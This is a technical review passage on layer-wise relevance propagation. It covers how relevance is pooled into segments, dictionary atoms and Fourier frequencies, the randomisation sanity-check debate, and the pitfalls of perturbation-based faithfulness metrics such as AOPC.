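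Putting a decoder in front of the network makes the code the input and the pixels a hidden layer. Software that automatically assigns the bounded-input rule to the first layer would then apply it to the code, where pixel limits have no meaning. For segments, the limits could be 0 (absent) and 1 (present). A segment with a code of 1 then contributes $V_{ik}^+$ to pixel $i$, as under the α1β0 rule, so negative pixels pass on no relevance. Atom weights, however, usually have no natural upper limit.

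For segments, the easiest solution is to keep the rule at the pixels and sum the heat map over each segment. This also keeps the relevance of zero-valued pixels, which would be lost in propagation through the decoder because a segment contributes nothing to them. If black is 0, these pixels can include important evidence, such as the gap at the top of a 4. For a dictionary, a user can merge the decoder with the first layer or choose a pixel rule that gives zero-valued pixels no relevance.

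### Coarser maps without a decoder

A propagation rule can also make a heat map coarser by itself. In *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) chose a cut-off layer below which every neuron divides its relevance evenly among its inputs, regardless of its weights. Below the cut-off, a pixel's share depends only on which neurons have that pixel in their field of view. Moving the cut-off up the network gives a coarser map.

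One study compared a convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier, a relative of the bag-of-words models, on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. The fine maps showed local cues. In a picture of a dog in the snow, the Fisher vector classifier responded to black pebbles that looked like eyes. The coarse maps showed the general area each model relied on. These observations were made by eye, without a numerical test.

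Unlike segments, the regions behind a coarse map overlap and do not follow the outlines of objects. The method also fails in fully connected layers, where an even split gives every input the same relevance. It gives relevance to pixels regardless of their values, so its maps have no proper context vector and atom scores cannot be based on them.

### Do the maps depend on the later layers?

The most serious criticism of some LRP rules is that their maps hardly depend on the last layers of the network, although those layers determine the predicted class. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that replaces the network's weights with random ones, starting with the last layer, and compares the maps before and after. If the maps explain the model, they should change.

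Sixt and colleagues found that several popular methods, including LRP with α1β0, failed this check, and they gave a mathematical reason. Under α1β0, no neuron passes on a negative share, so the backward pass multiplies a chain of matrices without negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product of a long chain of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same map.

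Suppose a network has two neurons per layer. One neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 40% to the second, and the other neuron does the reverse. If two classes start with all their relevance on opposite neurons, the first neuron's relevance differs between the classes by 0.2 after one layer, 0.04 after two and 0.008 after three. If the shares were 2 and −1 instead, the difference would triple at each layer. Negative shares therefore preserve the information about the class, but they can also amplify noise.

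Sixt and colleagues tested modified backpropagation methods on 200 ImageNet pictures with the networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The methods that failed produced almost the same map for the correct class as for a random one, with a structural similarity very close to 1 (identical), compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. They also started the backward pass from two random vectors and measured the cosine similarity of the results. It reached at least 0.99 for every modified backpropagation method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input. The results converged for the common setting α2β1. Much larger values of α and β avoided convergence but gave noisy maps.

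Mixing rules helped only partly. With LRP-0 in the fully connected layers of VGG-16 and the alpha-beta rule in the layers below, randomising the top layers did change the maps, but mostly by making whole areas stronger or weaker without altering the fine detail within them. In ResNet-50, mixing rules did not solve the problem.

### Replies from LRP's authors

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) agree that an explanation should depend on the model's parameters, but they object to ranking methods by how much the maps change when those parameters are randomized. Several of them also co-wrote the original LRP paper.

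One objection to the check is that a noisy method can look sensitive to the model just because it is noisy. Maps of unrelated random values provably have close to the lowest possible expected similarity. Another objection is that a partly randomised network keeps much of its behaviour. If the untouched lower layers ignore a patch of grass, the whole network still ignores it. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry activations past the randomised layer. Randomising one late layer of ResNet-34 left the class scores correlated with the original ones, and the LRP maps barely changed.

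For their third piece of evidence, Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 pictures. The regions found by several versions of LRP mattered more to the prediction than those found by Gradient × Input or Integrated Gradients, although the gradient methods did better in the randomisation check. They conclude that the check can show whether randomisation has any effect on the maps, but should not be used to rank methods that pass.

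These are good reasons not to score a method higher for large changes. They don't explain why α1β0 gives nearly the same map for two different classes, because that experiment doesn't change the network's weights. Binder and colleagues also didn't rely on α1β0 throughout the network. For VGG-16, they used the bounded-input rule at the pixels, LRP-γ with γ decreasing from 1 to 0.01 in the convolutional layers, and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers.

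Later work has added two explanations. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, also co-written by Binder, proves limits on the values of alpha-beta maps that do not depend on the size of the network's weights. It presents this as a form of robustness and as the reason the maps change little under randomisation, but a user who wants to know what the weights do may consider it a defect. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps show the input information used in the decision and do not score the inputs. On that reading, treating a unit's relevance as its percentage of the class score would be a mistake.

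*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the alpha-beta rule as a distribution over paths from the output back to the input. These distributions differed clearly between trained and randomised networks, even when their heat maps looked alike. This suggests that some of the information missing from the heat map exists before it is drawn. Segment and atom scores are computed from the heat map, so they lack this information too.

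### Pooling hides the problem

Summing relevance over segments cannot restore information about the class. If the relevance map for "cat" is a positive constant multiple of the map for "dog", the segment scores differ by the same factor, and the segments rank in the same order. The same is true of atom scores. Summing over segments may even hide the problem, because a neatly outlined animal looks more convincing than scattered edges.

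A partial exception arises when mixed rules in VGG-16 adjust the strength of whole areas but not the detail within them. The sum over a large segment then keeps the part that depends on the class, so segment scores may be more trustworthy than the pixel scores they come from. Atoms with fine patterns would benefit less. No experiment described here has tested this, but a user can easily check a rule by scoring the same units for a second class. If the scores barely change apart from their scale, the rule is unsuitable for explaining why the model chose one class over the other.

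Some applications may not need maps that distinguish classes. Sixt and colleagues suggest that this is true of the brain scans studied by Böhle and colleagues, because local features are enough to predict Alzheimer's disease and a scan contains little conflicting evidence.

### Comparisons of rules and transformers

No rule has worked best in every case. The 2017 overview *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* reported that α2β1 worked well on the network CaffeNet, while α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. *EVO-LRP* tuned the rules' parameters automatically with an evolutionary search. The tuned alpha-beta rule gave the best balance of faithfulness to the model, sparse maps and stability under small input changes. Tuning made the epsilon rule's maps sparse but improved its faithfulness and stability only a little.

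Transformers need additional rules because they multiply activations together and normalise them using statistics of the input. One approach treats the attention weights and normalisation statistics as constants. AttnLRP, a widely used set of rules, also propagates relevance through the calculation of the attention weights. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that one can implement such rules as Gradient × Input by changing only the product, normalisation and activation layers. Linear layers stay the same, so a linear decoder needs no modification.

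*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that AttnLRP's results depend on how a program groups its multiplications. AttnLRP gives each factor of a product half of the relevance. If a program computes $abc$ as $(ab)c$, then $c$ gets half and $a$ and $b$ get a quarter each. If it computes $a(bc)$, then $a$ gets half. Both groupings produce the same output but different explanations, and therefore different unit scores. The paper also compares AttnLRP with a variant that bypasses the attention weights' softmax. The variant agrees better with the effect of removing one input at a time, especially in the middle and later layers.

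For image transformers, *Playing the Network Backward* reports that a modified alpha-beta rule placed more of the relevance on the labelled object than any competing method, including those designed for transformers. Its best configuration scored 0.711 for localisation, and this fell to 0.624 when plain gradients replaced the special treatment of attention. The localisation score rewards relevance on the object even if the model used the background.

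*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) selected the most faithful combination of rules for each of three transformers that model cells. The combination included the epsilon rule for two of them but not for the third. LRP with these combinations was more faithful than the other explanation methods on all three models. But the study used the same evaluation to choose the rules and to compare the methods, which gives LRP an advantage over any method not tuned on that evaluation.

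## How well have segment and atom scores been tested?

If a segment has a high score, removing it should lower the model's output. The flipping test checks this by removing units one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring one, and rerunning the model after each removal. Bach and colleagues flipped single pixels in 2015, and a later version replaced patches of 9 × 9 pixels, ranked by the relevance of the central pixel. In 2020, Apicella and colleagues adapted the test to remove a whole segment or atom at each step. Other researchers have since flipped time intervals, frequencies and subspaces inside a network.

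### The area over the perturbation curve

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) condenses a run into one number:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \Bigl\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Bigr\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the intact picture, $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ removals, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets average over pictures. AOPC is therefore the average drop in the score during the run, and is larger when the influential units are removed early.

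The four-pixel linear model from earlier has a score of 8 and pixel relevances of 2, −1, 6 and 1. In the table, removing a pixel or segment means setting it to zero, and removing an atom means subtracting it from the picture. Each unit's score equals the drop in the model's score when that unit is removed, so all four explanations are perfect by this measure.

| Units | Scores, highest first | Total drop after each removal | AOPC | Average AOPC of random orders |
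|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 6, 2, 1, −1 | 6, 8, 9, 8 | 6.2 | 4 |
| Segments {3, 4} and {1, 2} | 7, 1 | 7, 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Segments {2, 3, 4} and {1} | 6, 2 | 6, 8 | 4.67 | 4 |
| Two atoms, residual kept | 6, 1 | 6, 7 | 4.33 | 3.5 |

The AOPC still ranges from 4.33 to 6.2, because it depends on the number of units and how the evidence is divided among them. A higher AOPC for one kind of unit therefore doesn't prove that the explanation is more accurate. In a linear model, removing units in random order gives an average AOPC of half the drop caused by removing every unit.

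### The 2020 comparison with LIME and Explanation-Maximization

For segments, Apicella and colleagues explained how VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, classified photographs from the STL-10 dataset. They compared their LRP scores with LIME's and used Quickshift segments for both, so the two methods ranked the same units. For atoms, they trained their own network to recognise emotions in the JAFFE face photographs, reaching 94% test accuracy. They compared its LRP atom scores with Explanation-Maximization. In both experiments, they filled each removed region with random values from a uniform distribution.

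LRP had the better AOPC curve in both comparisons. The paper reports these results only as curves, plotted relative to a random order. Apicella and colleagues write that their method outperforms LIME, but in the conclusion they call its performance comparable to that of other methods.

The test suits segments better than atoms, because filling an atom's region with noise also destroys what other atoms contribute there. In the four-pixel example, both atoms cover pixel 3, so noise over the first atom wipes out half of the second. Noise over an atom that covers most of a face would wipe out the whole face. Subtracting $u_k v_k$ from the picture, as in the table above, removes only that atom.

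### The later results and their problems

In their paper on autoencoders, Apicella and colleagues published AOPC values for 100 STL-10 photographs and 50 portraits from the Aberdeen collection. They again replaced segments with random noise.

| Method that ranked the segments | STL-10 photographs | Aberdeen faces |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| LRP, flat segments | 0.598 | 0.571 |
| LRP, nested segments | 0.732 | 0.661 |

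They also report 0.595 for the latent variables of their variational autoencoder. The value appears in the STL-10 table, although they ran that experiment on the Aberdeen faces. They warn against comparing it with the other values, because changing one latent variable can alter the whole picture.

LIME's values are suspiciously low. Once noise has replaced every segment, a network with 1,000 classes should give the original class a probability near zero, so every complete run should end with the same large drop, whatever the order. The average drop of 0.732 for nested segments is possible only if the starting probability averaged at least 0.732, so the full drop should average at least about that much. If the network behaves roughly like a linear model, a random order should score about half of this, somewhere near 0.37.

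LIME could score 0.042 in complete runs on the same photographs only if each photograph had about 18 segments or more and the probability stayed almost unchanged until the last segment was removed, which would mean LIME had ranked the segments in nearly the worst possible order.

A more plausible explanation is that the runs stopped early. The published values come from the last perturbation step, and $L$ is the number of steps, which may be smaller than the number of segments. If the segments were small, removing a few of them in LIME's order might hardly change the output, and the values would then describe only the top few segments.

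The values might also be relative to a random order, as the 2020 curves are. LIME would then have done slightly better than chance, and the nested segments would have beaten a random order by 0.732. But the AOPC of a probability cannot exceed 1, so the random order could have scored at most 0.268, which is low for pictures that are filling up with noise.

The random-order curve could help settle this. Apicella and colleagues plot one next to the curves for LIME and the nested segments, but leave it out of their tables. If LIME's curve is far below the random one, the comparison probably has a fault, such as a reversed ranking or LIME scores for the wrong class. If the two curves are close, LIME's scores were merely uninformative.

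The face results are odd for a different reason. That network classifies faces as male or female, so removing all the evidence should leave its output near 0.5. An average drop of 0.661 means that it often switched to the other class. Removing the strongest evidence first can cause this, because the opposing evidence remains. Noise can also cause it if the network tends to classify noise as one sex.

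The advantage of nested over flat segments does not show that nesting improves the scores, because both decoders give identical scores when their finest segments are the same. The nested run removed segments in a different order, taking out all the fine segments inside the best coarse region before moving to the next region. It may also have used different segments, since the flat decoder had one level of segmentation and the nested decoder had three. LIME and the nested decoder use the same finest segments in the example curves, so comparing those two is fairer.

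Apicella and colleagues conclude that their method performs comparably to LIME, although its values in their tables are 14 to 47 times higher than LIME's. The results give some support to LRP's ranking of segments, but the size of its advantage over LIME is unknown.

### What should replace a removed segment?

Replacing a bird in a photograph with coloured static may lower a classifier's output because the bird is missing or because the noise is unfamiliar. A classifier trained on photographs has probably never seen a bird-shaped patch of static. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrated this problem by adding a random ranking to a pixel-flipping comparison, and concluded that both causes contribute to the fall in output.

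A fast initial drop can also be misleading. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Integrated Gradients produced by far the fastest drop at first, then stagnated. The review treats this as a sign of adversarial examples, small changes that fool a network without removing what it relies on. It reports that LRP did not encounter them.

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024), Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff measured how much these choices matter. They removed segments at random and filled the gaps with the average colour of the dataset, a colour from the same picture, a piece of another photograph, a simple fill based on the surrounding pixels, or new content from a diffusion model, which generates realistic images. They then recorded how well the classifier still recognised the original class. A slow decline in recognition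 means the classifier can still use what remains of the picture.

Diffusion gave the slowest decline. Pieces of other photographs were realistic but did badly because they did not fit the rest of the picture. The choice of replacement caused the most variation (0.188), followed by the number of segments (0.074) and the classifier (0.055). The shape of the segments mattered least (0.037), which suggests that compute-intensive segmentation does little to make a flipping test more reliable.

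Replacing a semantic segment with a flat colour can fail to hide the object, because the segment's outline stays visible. If the segment follows the outline of a bird, for example, the classifier may still recognise the bird. Blücher and colleagues found that classifiers stayed more confident with such segments when the replacement was simple.

They then ranked standard explanation methods on 100 ImageNet pictures under 40 combinations of replacement, segment number and classifier. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the highest-scoring segments first, and 23 when they removed the lowest-scoring first. A researcher could therefore choose a combination that makes a favoured method win. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* demonstrates a deliberate attack that exploits this weakness by changing the outcome through seemingly innocent changes to the settings. It proposes ranking methods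 across many settings.

Blücher and colleagues address this problem by running the test in both directions and measuring the area between the two curves, which they call the symmetric relevance gain. A random ranking scores zero. With this measure, the 40 combinations produced only 7 different rankings of the methods, which differed mainly on the weaker ones.

The same study contains a better test of pooled LRP scores than either Naples experiment. It used 25 segments per picture, a ResNet-50 classifier and the simple fill from surrounding pixels.

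| Method | Symmetric relevance gain |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same replacement as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, average colour as replacement | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| Removing one segment at a time | 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.05 |

LRP did about as well as removing each segment in turn and needed only one backward pass. Shapley values did better, even when computed with a different replacement for removed segments than the test used, but they take far more computation. Blücher and colleagues averaged the pixel relevances within each segment, so the LRP result applies to segment means, not to the sums that a segment decoder gives.

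Gradient × Input is essentially LRP-0 in a ReLU network like this one, so the difference between 0.05 and 0.35 suggests that the choice of propagation rules still matters a great deal after pooling. The strong result for Shapley values makes LIME's near-zero AOPC harder to believe, since both methods estimate a segment's influence by removing segments.

Researchers have kept changing the test. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills the removed areas with generated content and uses randomly selected pixels as the lower bound. Its test separated good explanation methods from the random selection more clearly than older versions did. *Playing the Network Backward* fills the removed areas with the average colour and records the class score before softmax, because the probability can stay near 1 while the score is already falling. Two of its measures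 cover only the first 5% and the first 20% of the curve, before most of the picture is gone.

*From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) adapts AOPC to LRP scores for the channels of brain recordings. The model's output is positive for one class and negative for the other, so the order of removal has to depend on the sign. The paper reports its results relative to a random order, a comparison the Naples tables lack.

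The effect of replacement values also appears in a test by Prabhakaran and colleagues on 200 photographs and satellite images. For the deletion score, they removed the most important shapes first, and a lower value is better. For the insertion score, they restored them to an empty picture, and a higher value is better.

| Replacement | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the picture | 0.252 | 0.882 |
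| Mid-grey | 0.244 | 0.875 |
| Uniform noise | 0.197 | 0.852 |
| White | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| Blur | 0.192 | 0.822 |
| Black | 0.337 | 0.786 |

Noise looks like a better replacement than grey on the deletion test and a worse one on the insertion test. The method also uses the replacement to compute its Shapley values, so changing it altered both the explanations and the test.

Synthetic pictures avoid the replacement problem. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of artificial birds whose parts can be left out when the picture is generated, so removing a beak leaves no hole to fill. The dataset is well suited to testing segment scores, but the results may not carry over to photographs.

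### Putting different units on one scale

The four-pixel example showed that perfect explanations can have different AOPCs. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem across different models. The highest AOPC any order could reach averaged about 0.3 for one text classifier and 0.8 for another on the same dataset. An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the first classifier but poor for the second.

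Their solution is to find the highest and lowest AOPC that any order can reach and to rescale:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

The formula in the paper subtracts the maximum in the numerator, but the paper's algorithm subtracts the minimum. All four explanations in the example get a normalised value of 1, because each puts its units in the best possible order. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) had already recommended including a random order and a best-case order in every flipping test.

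Trying every order is impossible for more than a few units, so Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the orders step by step and keeps only the best few each time. This takes about $BN^2$ runs of the model for $N$ units, where $B$ is the number of orders kept. Keeping five was enough for most of their datasets, but one needed 1,000. Segments make normalisation practical because keeping five orders for a photograph with 21 segments would take about 2,200 runs, whereas the same search over 50,176 pixels would take more than 12 billion.

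Normalisation often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it hardly changed the ranking of explanation methods within one model (rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.99). However, those methods all ranked the same words. Flat segments, nested segments and atoms are different units, so normalisation could matter more when comparing them.

*Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compares different partitions of a scan using a correction that needs less computation. It rescales each curve using the first and last scores of the run and plots it against the fraction of units removed. This adjusts for different starting scores, but not for how the evidence is divided among the units. In the four-pixel example, dividing each AOPC by the final drop still leaves values between 0.58 and 0.78.

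Changing the number of units can improve a score even when the attribution method stays the same. Prabhakaran and colleagues discard shapes that overlap too much with those already chosen. When they raised the permitted overlap from 10% to 90%, which kept more shapes, the deletion score improved from 0.249 to 0.213 (lower is better) and the insertion score from 0.854 to 0.902. They also evaluate each method by removing its own units, so their comparisons with pixel and superpixel methods reflect both the quality of the scores and the choice of units.

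Having very few units causes the opposite problem, because a method can easily find the best order by chance. With two segments, a random order gets a normalised value of 1 half the time. A fair comparison would report the normalised value, the result of a random order and the number of units. It could also remove the same fixed patches for every method, ranking each patch by the relevance inside it. However, this would penalise units whose borders do not match the patches.

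Even a well-scaled flipping test measures only one aspect of an explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. One criterion is to remove the selected features and look for a large drop, while another is to keep only those features and check whether the prediction survives. In the earlier six-cross example, a single cross passes the second check but fails the first. Which criterion to use depends on what the user wants to know.

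### Do people understand segments better than pixels?

The original argument for larger units was that pixel maps leave too much interpretation to the user. Apicella and colleagues judged their explanations by eye and with AOPC. AOPC measures only how the classifier responds to changes in the input, so testing this argument requires a study with users.

Prabhakaran and colleagues ran a study with 43 participants from seven countries. Each participant saw 20 ImageNet pictures. For each one, they first saw one heat map and a masked version of the picture that showed only the most important area. They chose the object from four classes or answered "not sure". The visible area was the same size for every method. Next, participants saw the whole picture, its correct label and all four heat maps, and picked the one or two they found clearest and most accurate.

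| Method | Correct guesses | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| MorphoSHAP (shapes) | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| Grad-CAM (coarse heat map) | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| ShapBPT (regions that follow outlines) | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP (rectangles) | 81.6% | Not given |

People strongly preferred the shapes, but they recognised slightly more objects with Grad-CAM, which highlights blurred areas based on a late layer of the network. Accuracy differed across the four methods by a statistically significant amount overall, but this doesn't show that people were more accurate with shapes than with Grad-CAM. The median decision time was shortest for MorphoSHAP, at 6.78 seconds, but the differences in time were not significant.

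The guessing task measures whether a person can recognise the object from an area alone. A method that always outlined the main object would do well, even if the classifier relied on the background. The preference task has a similar weakness, because participants knew the correct label and could choose the map that best matched their idea of the object.

Knab and colleagues recruited participants for their user study through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them explanations of 20 pictures. Every explanation came from LIME and used segments, so their preference for Segment Anything helps with choosing a segmentation but does not show whether segments are easier to understand than pixels.

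Neither study showed participants an LRP pixel map next to the same map pooled into segments, and neither used dictionary atoms. A more direct test would give one group the pixel map and another the segment or atom scores, and ask both to predict how an edit to the picture will change the classifier's output. It should include pictures the classifier gets wrong, because participants can otherwise succeed by naming the object themselves.

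## What can a change of unit reveal?

Segments group neighboring pixels. A Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, and each of these units spans the whole recording. Researchers have used it to explain a single trained network in terms of time points, frequencies, and combinations of the two.

Each pixel in a photograph usually belongs to one object, but sounds add together. Each time point in a recording therefore mixes all the components, as Kechris and colleagues point out for signals in general. A sound wave's value at one instant might be 0.2 because a voice contributes 0.5 and a background hum −0.3, but neither contribution can be recovered from 0.2 alone. Pitch also depends on more than one time point, so a network that detects a steady tone may rely equally on every peak of the wave.

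### Relevance for frequencies

The inverse Fourier transform rebuilds a signal with $N$ time points from its waves:

$$x_n = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{N} - \varphi_k\right)$$

Wave $k$ completes $k$ cycles during the recording. Its amplitude is $r_k$ (including the transform's scaling constant), and its phase $\varphi_k$ shifts it in time. Wave 0 is constant and equals the signal's mean. For real signals, the upper half of the frequencies mirrors the lower half, so only half of the scores are needed.

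Vielhaben and colleagues put this inverse transform in front of the network as a virtual layer. Each wave then acts like a dictionary atom with its amplitude as the weight, so the formula for an atom's score becomes

$$R_k = r_k \sum_n \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{N} - \varphi_k\right) \frac{R_n}{x_n}$$

The fraction $R_n / x_n$ is the context vector, the network's response at time $n$. A frequency therefore scores highly if its wave is strong in the signal and the network's response rises and falls with it. If the response moves in the opposite direction, the score is negative. The total relevance stays the same because the waves add up to the signal with no residual.

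The table compares time and frequency scores for three linear models. The signal 3, 1, −1, 1 is the sum of a mean of 1 and the slow wave 2, 0, −2, 0. Each pair of mirrored frequencies shares one entry.

| What the model computes | Signal | Relevance of the four time points | Relevance of mean, slow wave, fast wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all values | 3, 1, −1, 1 | 3, 1, −1, 1 | 4, 0, 0 |
| First value minus third | 3, 1, −1, 1 | 3, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 4, 0 |
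| First value only | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 1 |

The first model responds only to the mean, but its time scores follow the shape of the signal, so the peak looks most important. The second responds equally to the crest and the trough of the slow wave. Its time scores make the crest look three times as important as the trough, because the mean, which the model ignores, adds to the crest and offsets part of the trough. The frequency scores correctly show what each model responds to. No grouping of time points could do this, since the mean and the wave span the same time points.

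The third model shows the opposite case. It relies on a single click, which the time scores locate exactly and the frequency scores split three ways.

### Frequencies within time windows

Frequency scores do not show when something happened. The short-time Fourier transform recovers some of this information by cutting the signal into windows and transforming each one separately. Frequency $k$ in window $m$ then receives

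$$R_{m,k} = r_{m,k} \sum_n \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{N} - \varphi_{m,k}\right) \frac{1}{W_n}\, \frac{R_n}{x_n}$$

where $W_n$ is the sum of all the window functions at time $n$. Dividing by it corrects for overlapping windows.

The total relevance is the same for any set of windows that covers the signal. According to Vielhaben and colleagues, the scores within each window add up to the relevance of its time points only if the windows are rectangular and placed side by side. Their sharp edges introduce frequencies that are not in the sound, an effect called spectral leakage. Windows with smooth edges leak less into distant frequencies, but they blur neighbouring frequencies together and have to overlap.

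Short windows also separate frequencies poorly. A window one tenth as long as the recording can distinguish two waves only if their frequencies differ by at least about ten cycles per recording.

### Signals with known answers

To check the scores against a known answer, Vielhaben and colleagues generated signals of 2,560 time points by adding up tones. They trained a small network to report which of four frequencies (5, 16, 32 and 53 cycles per recording) each signal contained. The network was right in at least 99.7% of cases, so they assumed it relied on those frequencies. They then measured what fraction of the positive relevance fell on the correct ones.

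| Units | Little noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Time-frequency, window of 1/2 the signal | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Time-frequency, window of 1/4 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Time-frequency, window of 1/10 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The time scores for the same network were spread almost evenly over the signal and did not reveal the four frequencies. With strong noise, some relevance went to frequencies above those of the tones, where there was only noise. When the researchers left out those higher frequencies, the difference between 0.94 and 0.80 disappeared. Narrow windows did badly because they reduced frequency resolution without any benefit, since the tones lasted for the whole signal.

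Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input had the same scores as LRP because the small network was almost linear. The experiment therefore supports using frequencies as units, but not choosing LRP over other methods.

Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) repeated the task in *FreqRISE*, with a less favourable result. They checked whether the highest-scoring frequencies were the correct ones. LRP found 99.1% of the correct frequencies for a network trained with little noise, but only 63.8% for one trained with strong noise. The test signals had no added noise, which suggests that the problem lay in what the network had learned. Their own method, which removes random sets of frequencies and averages the network's outputs, found 100% in both cases, but it runs the network 3,000 times per signal, while LRP needs one backward pass.

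### One speech network in three kinds of unit

AudioMNIST contains 30,000 recordings of 60 people saying the digits 0 to 9. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network on the raw sound waves, each 8,000 time points long, and it recognised 96% of the digits. They explained its predictions with LRP in all three kinds of unit and measured each map's complexity as its Shannon entropy, which is low when a few units have most of the relevance. They also ran flipping tests in two directions, deleting the highest-scoring units from the recording or adding them to an empty one.

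| LRP result | Frequency | Time | Time-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity (lower is simpler) | 6.00 | 6.69 | 7.26 |
| Number of units | 4,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Addition (higher is better) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Vielhaben and colleagues take the frequency map's low complexity as a sign that frequencies are the most informative units for this network. But complexity is measured as entropy, which also depends on the number of units. The frequency map's complexity of 6.00 corresponds to relevance spread evenly over about 400 units, the time map's 6.69 to about 800, and the time-frequency map's 7.26 to about 1,400. If the entropy covers half the spectrum, as their flipping test does, these are 10% of the frequencies, 10% of the time points and 4% of the time-frequency units. Relative to the number of units, relevance is then no more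 concentrated in frequency than in time, and it is most concentrated in the time-frequency map. This fits the maps' appearance better, since the researchers saw distinct peaks in both frequency and time-frequency but a fairly even spread over time. They suspected that leakage from the rectangular windows had raised the time-frequency map's complexity.

LRP did not score better with frequencies in the flipping tests either. Time points scored best when units were added and tied with frequencies when units were deleted. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that these comparisons are unreliable, because deleting a frequency distorts a recording differently from deleting a time point. They give more weight to the start of the curves, before the distortions build up, where frequency and time-frequency units changed the output quickly. For Integrated Gradients, the addition score was much better with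 frequencies (0.60) than with time points (0.34), so the effect of the unit depends on the attribution method.

Brüsch and colleagues deleted up to half of the units in a similar digit network. LRP scored 0.144 with time points, 0.134 with time-frequency units and 0.128 with frequencies, where lower is better. Their masking method improved much more than LRP, from 0.207 with time points to 0.076 with time-frequency units. They noticed that LRP's time-frequency maps seemed to follow the loudness of the signal. The formula makes this likely, because it multiplies the network's response by the amplitude.

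Researchers can also use frequencies to compare networks that take different inputs. Vielhaben and colleagues trained one network to recognise a speaker's sex from the sound wave and another to do so from the spectrum. The two networks' frequency scores had an average correlation of only 0.43. The first network used the fundamental frequency of the voice and its harmonics (multiples of that frequency). The second relied mostly on the fundamental, but for female voices it also used frequencies of 18–20 Hz, which contain only noise.

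### Two shortcuts that time scores obscured

A network can reach high accuracy by relying on a shortcut, a cue that happens to accompany a class in the training data. Vielhaben and colleagues created one by adding pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to every spoken zero. The network trained on these recordings learned the shortcut and labelled 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit.

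When relevance was assigned to time points, the explanation of a spoken zero from the network with the shortcut looked much like that from a normal network. The noise ran through the whole recording, including the word, so each time point's score combined noise and speech. The only visible clue was some relevance in the silence before and after the word. The difference was obvious when relevance was assigned to frequencies, because the network with the shortcut concentrated it below 50 Hz, while the normal network concentrated it on the voice's fundamental and harmonics.

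The second shortcut was unplanned. A network that sorted single heartbeats into five categories with 95.3% accuracy appeared to focus on the QRS complex, the sharp spike that cardiologists also examine. But in 44.3% of the test recordings, the highest-scoring frequency was $k = 0$, the mean of the signal, and the percentage was even higher for normal beats. Time scores can hide this, as the first model in the table of linear models shows. If a network adds up all the values, its time map is a copy of the heartbeat, so the spike gets the highest score.

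The evidence is weaker here than for the pink noise, because the 44.3% is based only on which frequency ranked first. A sharp spike spreads its relevance over many frequencies, so the mean can rank first even when the spike has more relevance overall. The mean may also carry some medical information, because the recordings were all padded to the same length and their mean therefore partly depends on how long the beat lasted. A direct test would add a constant to each recording and check whether the network's answer changes.

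### Other transforms and attribution methods

In the extended Integrated Gradients of Kechris and colleagues, $z$ is the transformed signal, $\hat z$ the transformed reference input and $g$ the network with the inverse transform in front. Component $k$ receives

$$R_k = 2 \int_0^1 \mathrm{Re}\!\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_k}\,(z_k - \hat z_k)\right] dt$$

with the derivative taken along the straight line from $\hat z$ to $z$. For the Fourier transform, they show that this is equivalent to a virtual layer on top of ordinary Integrated Gradients. The extension is more useful for other transforms, including nonlinear ones.

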